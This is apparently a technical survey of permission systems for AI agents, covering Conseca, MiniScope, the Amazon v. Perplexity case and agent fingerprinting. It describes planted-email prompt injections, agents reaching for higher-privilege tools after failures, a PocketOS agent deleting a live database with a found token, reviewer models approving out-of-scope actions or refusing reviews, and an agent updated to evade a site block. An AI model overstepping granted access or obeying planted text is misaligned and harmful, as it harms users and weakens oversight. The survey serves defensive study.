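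In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deletion and allows the agent to send mail only from the user's account, to addresses at the firm's domain, with "urgent" in the subject line. Even this short policy has faults. The agent could not reply under the subject "Server down", because it lacks the word "urgent". The written reason for the rule limits recipients to the user's list of work addresses, but the rule's pattern accepts any address at the domain, so someone who read only the reason would approve a wider rule than they expected.

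Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 computer tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a long-outdated model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and zero with one that forbade all changes. They then planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

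That last case is hard for any system of this kind. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the right policy depends on the email, which the policy model is not allowed to read. Trusting more context would make the rules more precise but give attackers more places to plant text. Conseca also judges each action separately, so a policy that lets an agent send one email also lets it send hundreds.

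*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out which permissions an agent needs without relying on a model to decide. The system uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account at another service without knowing the password. Services that use OAuth divide their functions into scopes, such as reading mail or sending it. The system treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and an optimization program finds the minimal set of scopes that covers it. For example, if a mail service offered separate scopes for reading, sending and full access, the system would choose the reading and sending scopes for a plan to read a message and answer it. It then asks the user to approve any scopes they haven't already granted, and keeps the credentials away from the agent.

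MiniScope trusts the user's decisions and the services' descriptions of their own tools, but not the agent's model or the data that services return. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions. Proprietary models reached only 70% to 83% optimality, and open models reached 20% to 34%.

However, MiniScope's guarantee is only as precise as the scopes it uses. Permission to read mail may cover the whole mailbox, so a prompt injection could make the agent open other messages without exceeding its permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether there is only one minimal set of permissions. If access to either the user's calendar or their contacts would be enough for a task, somebody has to decide which is more sensitive.

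*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as how well authorization systems block attacks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

### Why least privilege depends on the plan

MiniScope minimizes the permissions for the plan it receives, even if another plan would need fewer. Zhou and Zhang turn their comparison of local and hosted processing into a rule for choosing the plan itself. For a goal g, let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that would produce a good enough result, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

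π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

In words, it should look for an adequate plan that needs nothing beyond the grant.

For Alice's summary, suppose the grant covers March's records, processing on the firm's own machines, and one message to Alice. The assistant could summarize the records locally. It could also fetch the whole year's records and upload them to an outside analysis service:

| Permission | In the grant G | Local plan | Outside service |
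|---|---|---|---|
| Read March's records | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Read the rest of the year's records | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Send records to the analysis service | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Send the summary to Alice | Yes | Needed | Needed |

The second plan needs two permissions outside G. A system like MiniScope would prompt the employee to approve both. An employee who saw only this plan might reasonably assume the task required them.

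If no adequate plan fits within the grant, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the task. Sometimes neither plan is clearly less intrusive. A local plan might have to read payroll records, while the outside plan sends less sensitive figures to another firm. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the user what access each plan needs. Because an agent may have to inspect some resources before it knows which plans would work, they also propose authorizing a limited exploration first.

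### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Agents often don't look for the plan that needs the least access. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), systems usually enforce privilege when a tool runs and don't represent it in a way the agent can weigh while planning. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pick a more powerful tool than a task requires.

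The study used 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases and healthcare. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about the user's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that can also open emails and files. The simulation made the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent then had up to five turns to retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or choose a higher-privilege one.

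Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5. Failures made overreach more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the agent at PocketOS looked for another token after it met a credential mismatch.

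Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. One such method raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use to 27.0%. Instructions in the prompt also helped, but their effect weakened once the lower-privilege tools began to fail.

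These rates don't predict how often an agent will overreach in real use. The researchers caused the tool failures on purpose and kept only tasks with a clear difference in privilege, and newer models have since replaced the best ones they tested. The pattern after failures is more informative, because real tools fail too.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) found that telling agents how much privilege each tool had reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce them. On most models, though, the privilege information mainly delayed the switch to a high-privilege tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. Adding an instruction helped more. In the best configuration, agents completed 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege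 tool, up from 18.8%. That still leaves many tasks where only an enforced rule would keep the agent from using a high-privilege tool.

### Rules that users write themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the US who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email and a trip to the airport. The user's requests required 11 of these. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the requests.

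One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on actions that a reviewing model passed to them, which included all seven unrequested actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
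|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The adjusted gap from the second group was 14.5 points but was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

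Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything requested. But participants could not know that beforehand, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for these actions.

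Yan's definition of overreach includes some actions that users may have welcomed. For example, at least 84% of those asked in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. It is harder to argue that users welcomed some of the other actions they approved. Before the simulated day, participants judged examples of what the assistant might do. When an "ask" rule later required their approval for an unrequested action they had marked "never", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

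The study can't show why people who set their own rules approved more, since they saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about. No participant risked real money or data. Narrower rules might have worked better than the four broad categories. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a firm can't judge a permission system by how safe its users feel.

### Approval by habit

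An "ask" rule protects users only if they read the prompt and judge it correctly. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people get used to approving prompts.

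Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked six that it had allowed. The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers had no stake in the code and Anthropic was arguing for its new default. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

People seem to look more closely at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. But a plan is easier to judge than a single shell command, and it comes up less often. Yan's participants, who saw at most 18 prompts in plain language, also refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did, though the two tests are too different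 to compare directly.

### Models that review other models

Automatic review avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A fast first stage flags any doubtful action, and a second stage reasons about the flagged ones.

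On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more harmful actions through. It raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person.

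In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier makes the same mistake as the agent by treating this vague request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found many more errors of this kind. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks from a benchmark that deliberately leaves some limits unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent also selected a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

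| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Claude Code | The same dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, earlier test | 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Maintenance tasks with unstated limits | 54% | 37% |
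| Codex | Maintenance tasks with unstated limits | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Maintenance tasks with unstated limits | 80% | 31% |

A stronger reviewing model did not solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions when the researchers repeated the test, and a stronger one missed 82. Qwen Code's misses rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its reviews and the product treats a refusal as a block. This also stopped much legitimate work.

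The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. The agent and the reviewer both lacked this information and often made the same assumption about it. Using a different model as the reviewer is not enough to prevent this. Codex used different models for the two jobs and missed more than Qwen Code, which used one model for both.

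The researchers then stated the scope in each request, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files, in one environment and for one project. On the actions affected by unstated rules, misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to 20–26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. Wrongful blocks fell to 3% or less. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated. But the researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy user would probably leave something out.

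In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because their impact seemed limited. Limited impact should not make up for a lack of permission. A user has no right to approve the deletion of a colleague's file, even if the file is easy to restore.

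Automatic reviewers can also help against attackers, although the benefit depends on the agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, so the reviewer probably contributed little to the Claude result.

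### Fewer requests, with clearer limits

Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping the calls that carry out one decision into a single approval, and reusing that approval while its conditions still hold. Users would then see new prompts mainly when the agent requests access beyond what they approved. Each prompt should include the extra access requested and whether a less intrusive plan exists. Yan suggests that a system could also learn from repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow those messages without asking, while still asking about new recipients.

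A mistaken approval does more damage when it covers many calls, so the prompt has to state the approval's limits. Fewer prompts also leave more decisions to the reviewing model, which can't be expected to guess unstated limits. An administrator can set many of these limits in advance. For the office assistant, a standing rule might allow deletion only of drafts that belong to the employee making the request. A request to clear out old drafts would then not cover a colleague's report, even if the employee forgot to exclude it.

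The administrator can also set prohibitions that no approval can override. Within those limits, a system like Conseca can narrow the permissions for each task, and the user can judge the plan and any request to go beyond it. The automatic reviewer then handles the remaining calls. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, where even the automatic reviewer's lowest miss rates would be too high.

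## Why an application sees the agent as its user

The firm's records application has an export button that downloads the whole customer list. Suppose an administrator decides that staff may use it but agents may not. Whether the application can enforce that rule depends on which credential the agent uses.

### Four arrangements

**An agent in the user's browser.** When an employee, Maria, logs in to the records application, it sends her browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her login. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request so that she doesn't have to enter her password again. An agent built into the browser uses it to open pages and press buttons, so the application receives the same cookie whether Maria or the agent pressed "export". Educated Guesswork's blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* concludes that an agent sharing all of a browser's cookies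 and passwords is "basically the user". A second login step, such as a code sent to Maria's phone, doesn't help the application tell them apart if she completed it before the agent started.

**Coding agents often use the user's keys.** Many programs that manage servers or databases keep an access key in a file on the user's computer, and other programs running under the same account can usually read it. If the assistant starts such a program with `run_command`, the service receives Maria's valid key. Railway received a key this way when the PocketOS agent deleted a live database with a token that Crane had created. People also use keys in scheduled scripts, so a request at three in the morning isn't necessarily from an agent.

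A hosted agent runs on its vendor's machines, and Maria usually connects it through OAuth. The records application issues a token to the vendor's program and stores the permissions she approved, so it can identify the program on each request and block the export. But that program may do more than run an agent. If the vendor's product has both an ordinary export button and an AI assistant, and both use the same token, the records application can't distinguish their requests.

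When an agent has its own account, a rule can name it just as it would name a member of staff, but the application may not know which person the agent is working for. In 2024, the AI search company Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature bought goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) objects that customers could have struggled to return goods bought through accounts that weren't theirs. Some of Perplexity's accounts were Amazon Prime accounts like those people use, so a separate login reveals an agent only if the site knows who runs the account.

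| Arrangement | What the application receives | Who seems to be asking | Can it apply "agents may not export"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's browser | The user's login cookie | The user | No |
| Agent using the user's keys | The user's key | The user, or one of the user's scripts | No |
| Hosted agent with a token | A token issued to one program for one user | The program, acting for the user | Yes, but the rule covers the whole program |
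| Agent with its own account | The agent's login | The agent, often with no user named | Yes, if the account is registered as an agent's |

When the agent uses Maria's cookie or key, the application receives the operation, its arguments and the account, but nothing that shows whether an agent or a person sent the request, so a rule can't distinguish between them. The firm can forbid the export for everyone, including Maria, or allow it for everyone. It can also try to guess who is acting from fingerprints, which are measurable traits of a browser or its behaviour.

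The firm could move the rule to the host program, which can identify the call as coming from a model. This works for the assistant the firm supplies, but not for an AI browser that Maria installed herself.

### Audit logs

Suppose the application's log shows that Maria exported the customer list at 14:02. She may have pressed the button herself, the assistant may have misread her request, or planted text may have misled the assistant. The log entry would be identical in all three cases, but the firm would need to respond differently to each. If planted text was the cause, the firm would have to find it and check which other agents had read it.

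AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rates the risk of not separating agents from people as high. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* first warns against letting agents reuse human credentials, because the logs then don't show whether an agent or a person acted. The problem is milder when many agents share a single account, since the logs still show that an agent acted, but not which one.

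AWS recommends giving an agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs and never a person's. A separate identity isn't enough, because programs on AWS can temporarily take on another role. An agent that could take on an administrator's role would gain the administrator's rights and might leave log entries that look like a person's. AWS therefore advises an organisation-wide rule that denies human roles to any identity tagged as an agent. It also suggests putting "agent" in the name of every agent's role, because some log entries leave out the tags.

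When an agent works for a particular user, AWS wants the agent's token to name both the agent and the user, so that the agent never has to use the user's own credentials.

A firm whose agents still use people's logins can compare the application's log with the host program's record of tool calls. If both show the same export at the same moment, the assistant almost certainly made it. If the host program has no such record, Maria may have exported the list herself or used an agent that the firm doesn't monitor.

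### Revoking access

An agent that borrows a login is hard to cut off without also cutting off its user. If the firm ends Maria's session, she and the agent both lose access, and both regain it when she logs in again. To stop only the agent, somebody has to switch it off on her computer. Cancelling a borrowed key stops the agent and every script that relies on the key, so an administrator may hesitate to do it during an incident.

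The firm can cancel a hosted agent's token without affecting Maria's own login, but somebody has to remember to do it. AWS's service for agents stores such tokens separately for each agent and user, and an agent can keep retrieving a valid token without asking the user to log in again. Disabling an agent's own account doesn't affect Maria either. But if she leaves the firm and an administrator closes only her account, the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it.

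AWS's advice is practical for an organisation that controls both the agents and the accounts. An online shop can't assign roles to its customers' agents, so it relies on the agents' makers to identify them. Amazon sued Perplexity for refusing to identify its agent.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can look for goods on Amazon and buy them from the customer's own account. According to Kaba's letter, Perplexity had agreed after "Buy with Pro" to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the companies settled on terms. In August 2025 Amazon detected Comet's agent there and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past the block.

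Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork, alleges that Perplexity's agent "covertly poses as a human customer" using Google Chrome. Perplexity responded with a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation". In IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cries Foul Over Perplexity's Shady Tactics in AI Shopping*, a spokesperson compares Amazon to a store that lets customers hire only personal shoppers who work for the store.

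The Chrome charge concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each site to identify itself. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Educated Guesswork notes that other browsers built on Chrome's code, such as Vivaldi and Brave, also often send Chrome's string, because many sites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. Even with a string that correctly named Comet, Amazon could not have told the Assistant from a person, since people can also shop in Comet by hand. Kaba's letter therefore demands that Comet stop presenting itself as Chrome and that Perplexity identify the agent whenever it is at work.

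### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the central question was whether the customer's consent was enough to authorize the agent, or whether Amazon's terms of service controlled access. Chesney sided with Amazon, though the law firm WSGR notes that she considered the question close.

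According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures gathered its users' social media accounts in one place. The court held the company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop.

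The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But it never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for seven days and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

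At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested, as an analogy, that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one accessing the site, because the shopping stops as soon as someone cuts the connection to Perplexity.

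### The Ninth Circuit's account of the data path

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on how data moves between the customer, Perplexity and Amazon:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which also runs on the customer's computer, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
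3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

The court took this account largely from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supports Perplexity. McSherry, Noble and Crocker filed it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and four other organisations, including the browser maker Mozilla. The brief adds that the customer's Amazon password stays on the customer's device, and that Comet stores and sends login cookies just as Chrome and Firefox do. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

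The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" as a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person accessing Amazon's computers is therefore the customer, who uses the Assistant for help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court held that this alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. Because Perplexity had probably not accessed the servers, the judges didn't need to decide whose permission it needed.

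The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading could have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's claim under California law failed for a similar reason. The state's definition of access may be broader, but the rule Amazon relied on still requires a person who causes the access (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

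*Power Ventures* didn't settle the case, Ropes & Gray explain, because the earlier court had focused on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The judges found a closer comparison in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but in both cases the company's own servers never contacted the site.

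Educated Guesswork disputes that this distinction matters technically. Amazon's point about cutting the connection proves little, because Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer and the agent would then work without its servers. But a request from the customer's computer doesn't prove that the customer is in charge either. A vendor could send the browser instructions unrelated to what the customer asked for, and the resulting requests would still reach the site from the customer's address with the customer's cookie. The court's test of whose machine contacted the site is easy to apply, but it reveals little about who chose the action.

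### What the ruling left open

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in these two laws and to the facts before it. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", it wrote. Perplexity could still face other claims. WSGR mentions interference with property or contracts, and violations of the federal law against bypassing technical protections.

A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* quotes the terms' section on agents, which covers software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on someone's behalf. According to Kaba's letter, the terms require agents to identify themselves.

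Breaking such terms can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn, won a CFAA ruling from the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but the lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The footnote, however, refers to terms for Amazon's users, so Amazon's own customers are most clearly at risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. He worries that people could face serious liability for not checking whether each site they visit permits their software.

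The ruling may not protect hosted agents either. A hosted agent opens Amazon's site from its vendor's own computers, and Ropes & Gray think this could produce a different result. WSGR therefore advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools use. If they follow that advice, more agents will run in their users' browsers, where nothing in the login identifies them as agents.

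On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10 and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

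The lawsuit continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that server evidence contradicts. If Amazon can show that the data takes a different path from the one the judges described, the August decision may not apply. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. The August decision doesn't prevent this, because the judges decided only that Perplexity had probably not broken two hacking laws, and nobody had asked them to make Amazon admit agents.

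### Should an agent inherit its user's access?

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access rights as that person. They say the web's designers assumed that each visitor was one person who browsed at human speed, read for personal use and was accountable for what they did. Agents don't browse at human speed, so the paper proposes that sites limit how many requests an agent can make instead of blocking it. In return, the agent would declare its identity, its purpose and the person it represents.

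Several groups that opposed Amazon's reading of the law reached a similar conclusion about users' choice of tools. Jake Karr of the Knight First Amendment Institute says computer crime laws shouldn't penalise tools that automate "a user's access to their own information". The ACLU points out in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's argument isn't specific to AI and would cover other tools that automate a person's visits with their consent. Educated Guesswork gives the example that if a site can use its terms to control which software its visitors use, it could forbid ad blockers and sue any browser maker that built one in.

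These critics also distrust the site owners' motives. Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, and an agent can ignore them. According to Jones Day, Perplexity accused Amazon of suing to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon's best argument is about security. Kaba's letter cites reports that planted text could make Comet's agent act against its user, and Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration in which a Reddit page led to the theft of the user's email. If an attacker used a customer's agent to place orders, Amazon would have to deal with the fraud without knowing which orders to examine. Educated Guesswork doubts that this alone explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, but it concedes that attacks using planted text could take less effort.

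Kaba also complains that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add a purchase to an existing delivery. These problems mostly affect the customers who chose Comet, and those customers seem better placed than Amazon to decide whether Comet is worth using.

Sites that depend on advertising have a further reason to refuse agents, since an agent may read a page without a person seeing it. Bandara and colleagues cite a finding that by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. But a crawler collects pages in bulk for the company that runs it, so the figure is weak evidence about an agent doing a task for one person.

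The case for inherited access is weaker for a firm's internal systems. Maria can open the customer list because her job requires it, but the information belongs to the firm and concerns other people. She isn't entitled to give an agent all her access, and the firm has good reason to let the agent read one record but not export the list. Even on her own shopping account, an agent with her authority may not share her judgement. It can misread a request or follow planted instructions, so she might reasonably want the site to give it a lower spending limit than hers.

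A site can apply different limits to agents only if it knows which requests come from them. Amazon agrees with Bandara and colleagues that agents should identify themselves, but they disagree about whether a site may then turn them away. Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse to identify the Assistant, because the identifying string would also have let Amazon block it. As long as identifying an agent is likely to get it blocked, its maker has little incentive to do so, and sites will have to look for other evidence that a request comes from an agent.

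## Recognising agents by their browser and behaviour

When an agent uses Maria's login without identifying itself, the records application has only indirect evidence of whether she or the agent pressed "export". That evidence comes from the browser's description of itself, its network address, the technical traits of the connection and browser, and the visitor's behaviour over time. If the agent runs in Maria's own browser, only the behaviour is likely to differ. Researchers have separated agents from people almost perfectly by behaviour in controlled tests, but a real site has visitors and tasks that those tests left out.

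### Four kinds of signal

Every web request includes headers, short lines of text such as the user-agent string. A site can block visitors whose headers name an agent, but many agents, such as Comet, send a generic browser user-agent string (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, *FP-Agent*, 2026).

A request's network address gives a rough idea of where it comes from. Some vendors publish the addresses of the machines that run their agents, and a site can often tell a data centre from a home connection.

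A connection and browser fingerprint combines many small traits. Before an encrypted connection opens, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. After a page loads, its scripts can read the screen size, fonts and time zone. Most of these traits describe the computer. For example, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that six agent systems fell into two groups by the order in which they listed three encryption methods. Chrome changes that order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of the methods, so the order probably indicates what kind of machine an agent ran on rather than which agent it was.

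For behaviour, a script on the page can record typing, scrolling and pointer movement, and the server can time the requests.

| Signal | Agent on its vendor's machines | Agent in Maria's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name and headers | May name the agent | Usually the same as Maria's |
| Network address | Often a data centre | Maria's home or office |
| Connection and browser fingerprint | Traits of the vendor's machine | Traits of Maria's computer |
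| Behaviour over time | The agent's | The agent's while it works, Maria's otherwise |

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded browser traits and behaviour. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran on their vendors' machines, and the other five ran on the researchers' computers.

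Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, putting three keyboards in a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum thread. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 sessions.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It had to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to a person. They scored it by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

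F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of sessions assigned to a category that belong in it, and R is the share of the category's sessions that the classifier found. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Signals used | All three tasks in training | Forum task new | Flight task new | Shopping task new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
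| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the classifier used only browser traits, its errors came from confusing agents with one another. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, so it labelled all three as Atlas. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students and agents were using different computers. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could still share fingerprints in practice. If someone runs an agent as an extension in their own browser, both will have the same fingerprint, and even the score of 0.82 overstates how well the classifier would do in that case.

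Students waited an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a lot of variation, while the agents that typed averaged less than 10. Other agents pasted their text or filled in the field directly. Agents also tended to scroll in jumps, and their pointers moved to the next target without crossing the space in between.

### A new task

To find out whether the classifier would work on a new task, the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. Using behaviour alone, its F1 fell to 0.63 when flight booking was the task left out of training. Flight booking uses a long form with short text fields, a date picker and menus, which the shopping and forum tasks mostly lack. Some of the measurements depend more on the page than on the visitor. For instance, a person and an agent both have to change twenty fields to complete a twenty-field form.

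Mistaking one agent for another also counts as an error in the 0.63, so the figure doesn't show how many students the classifier would have labelled as agents. A site that only needs to separate agents from people might do better.

Adding browser traits kept the score at 0.93 or higher. But the agents used the same few machines in training and testing, so the classifier could recognise the machine even when the behaviour was unfamiliar. Browser traits would help much less on a public site, where most agents would run on machines that were not in its training data.

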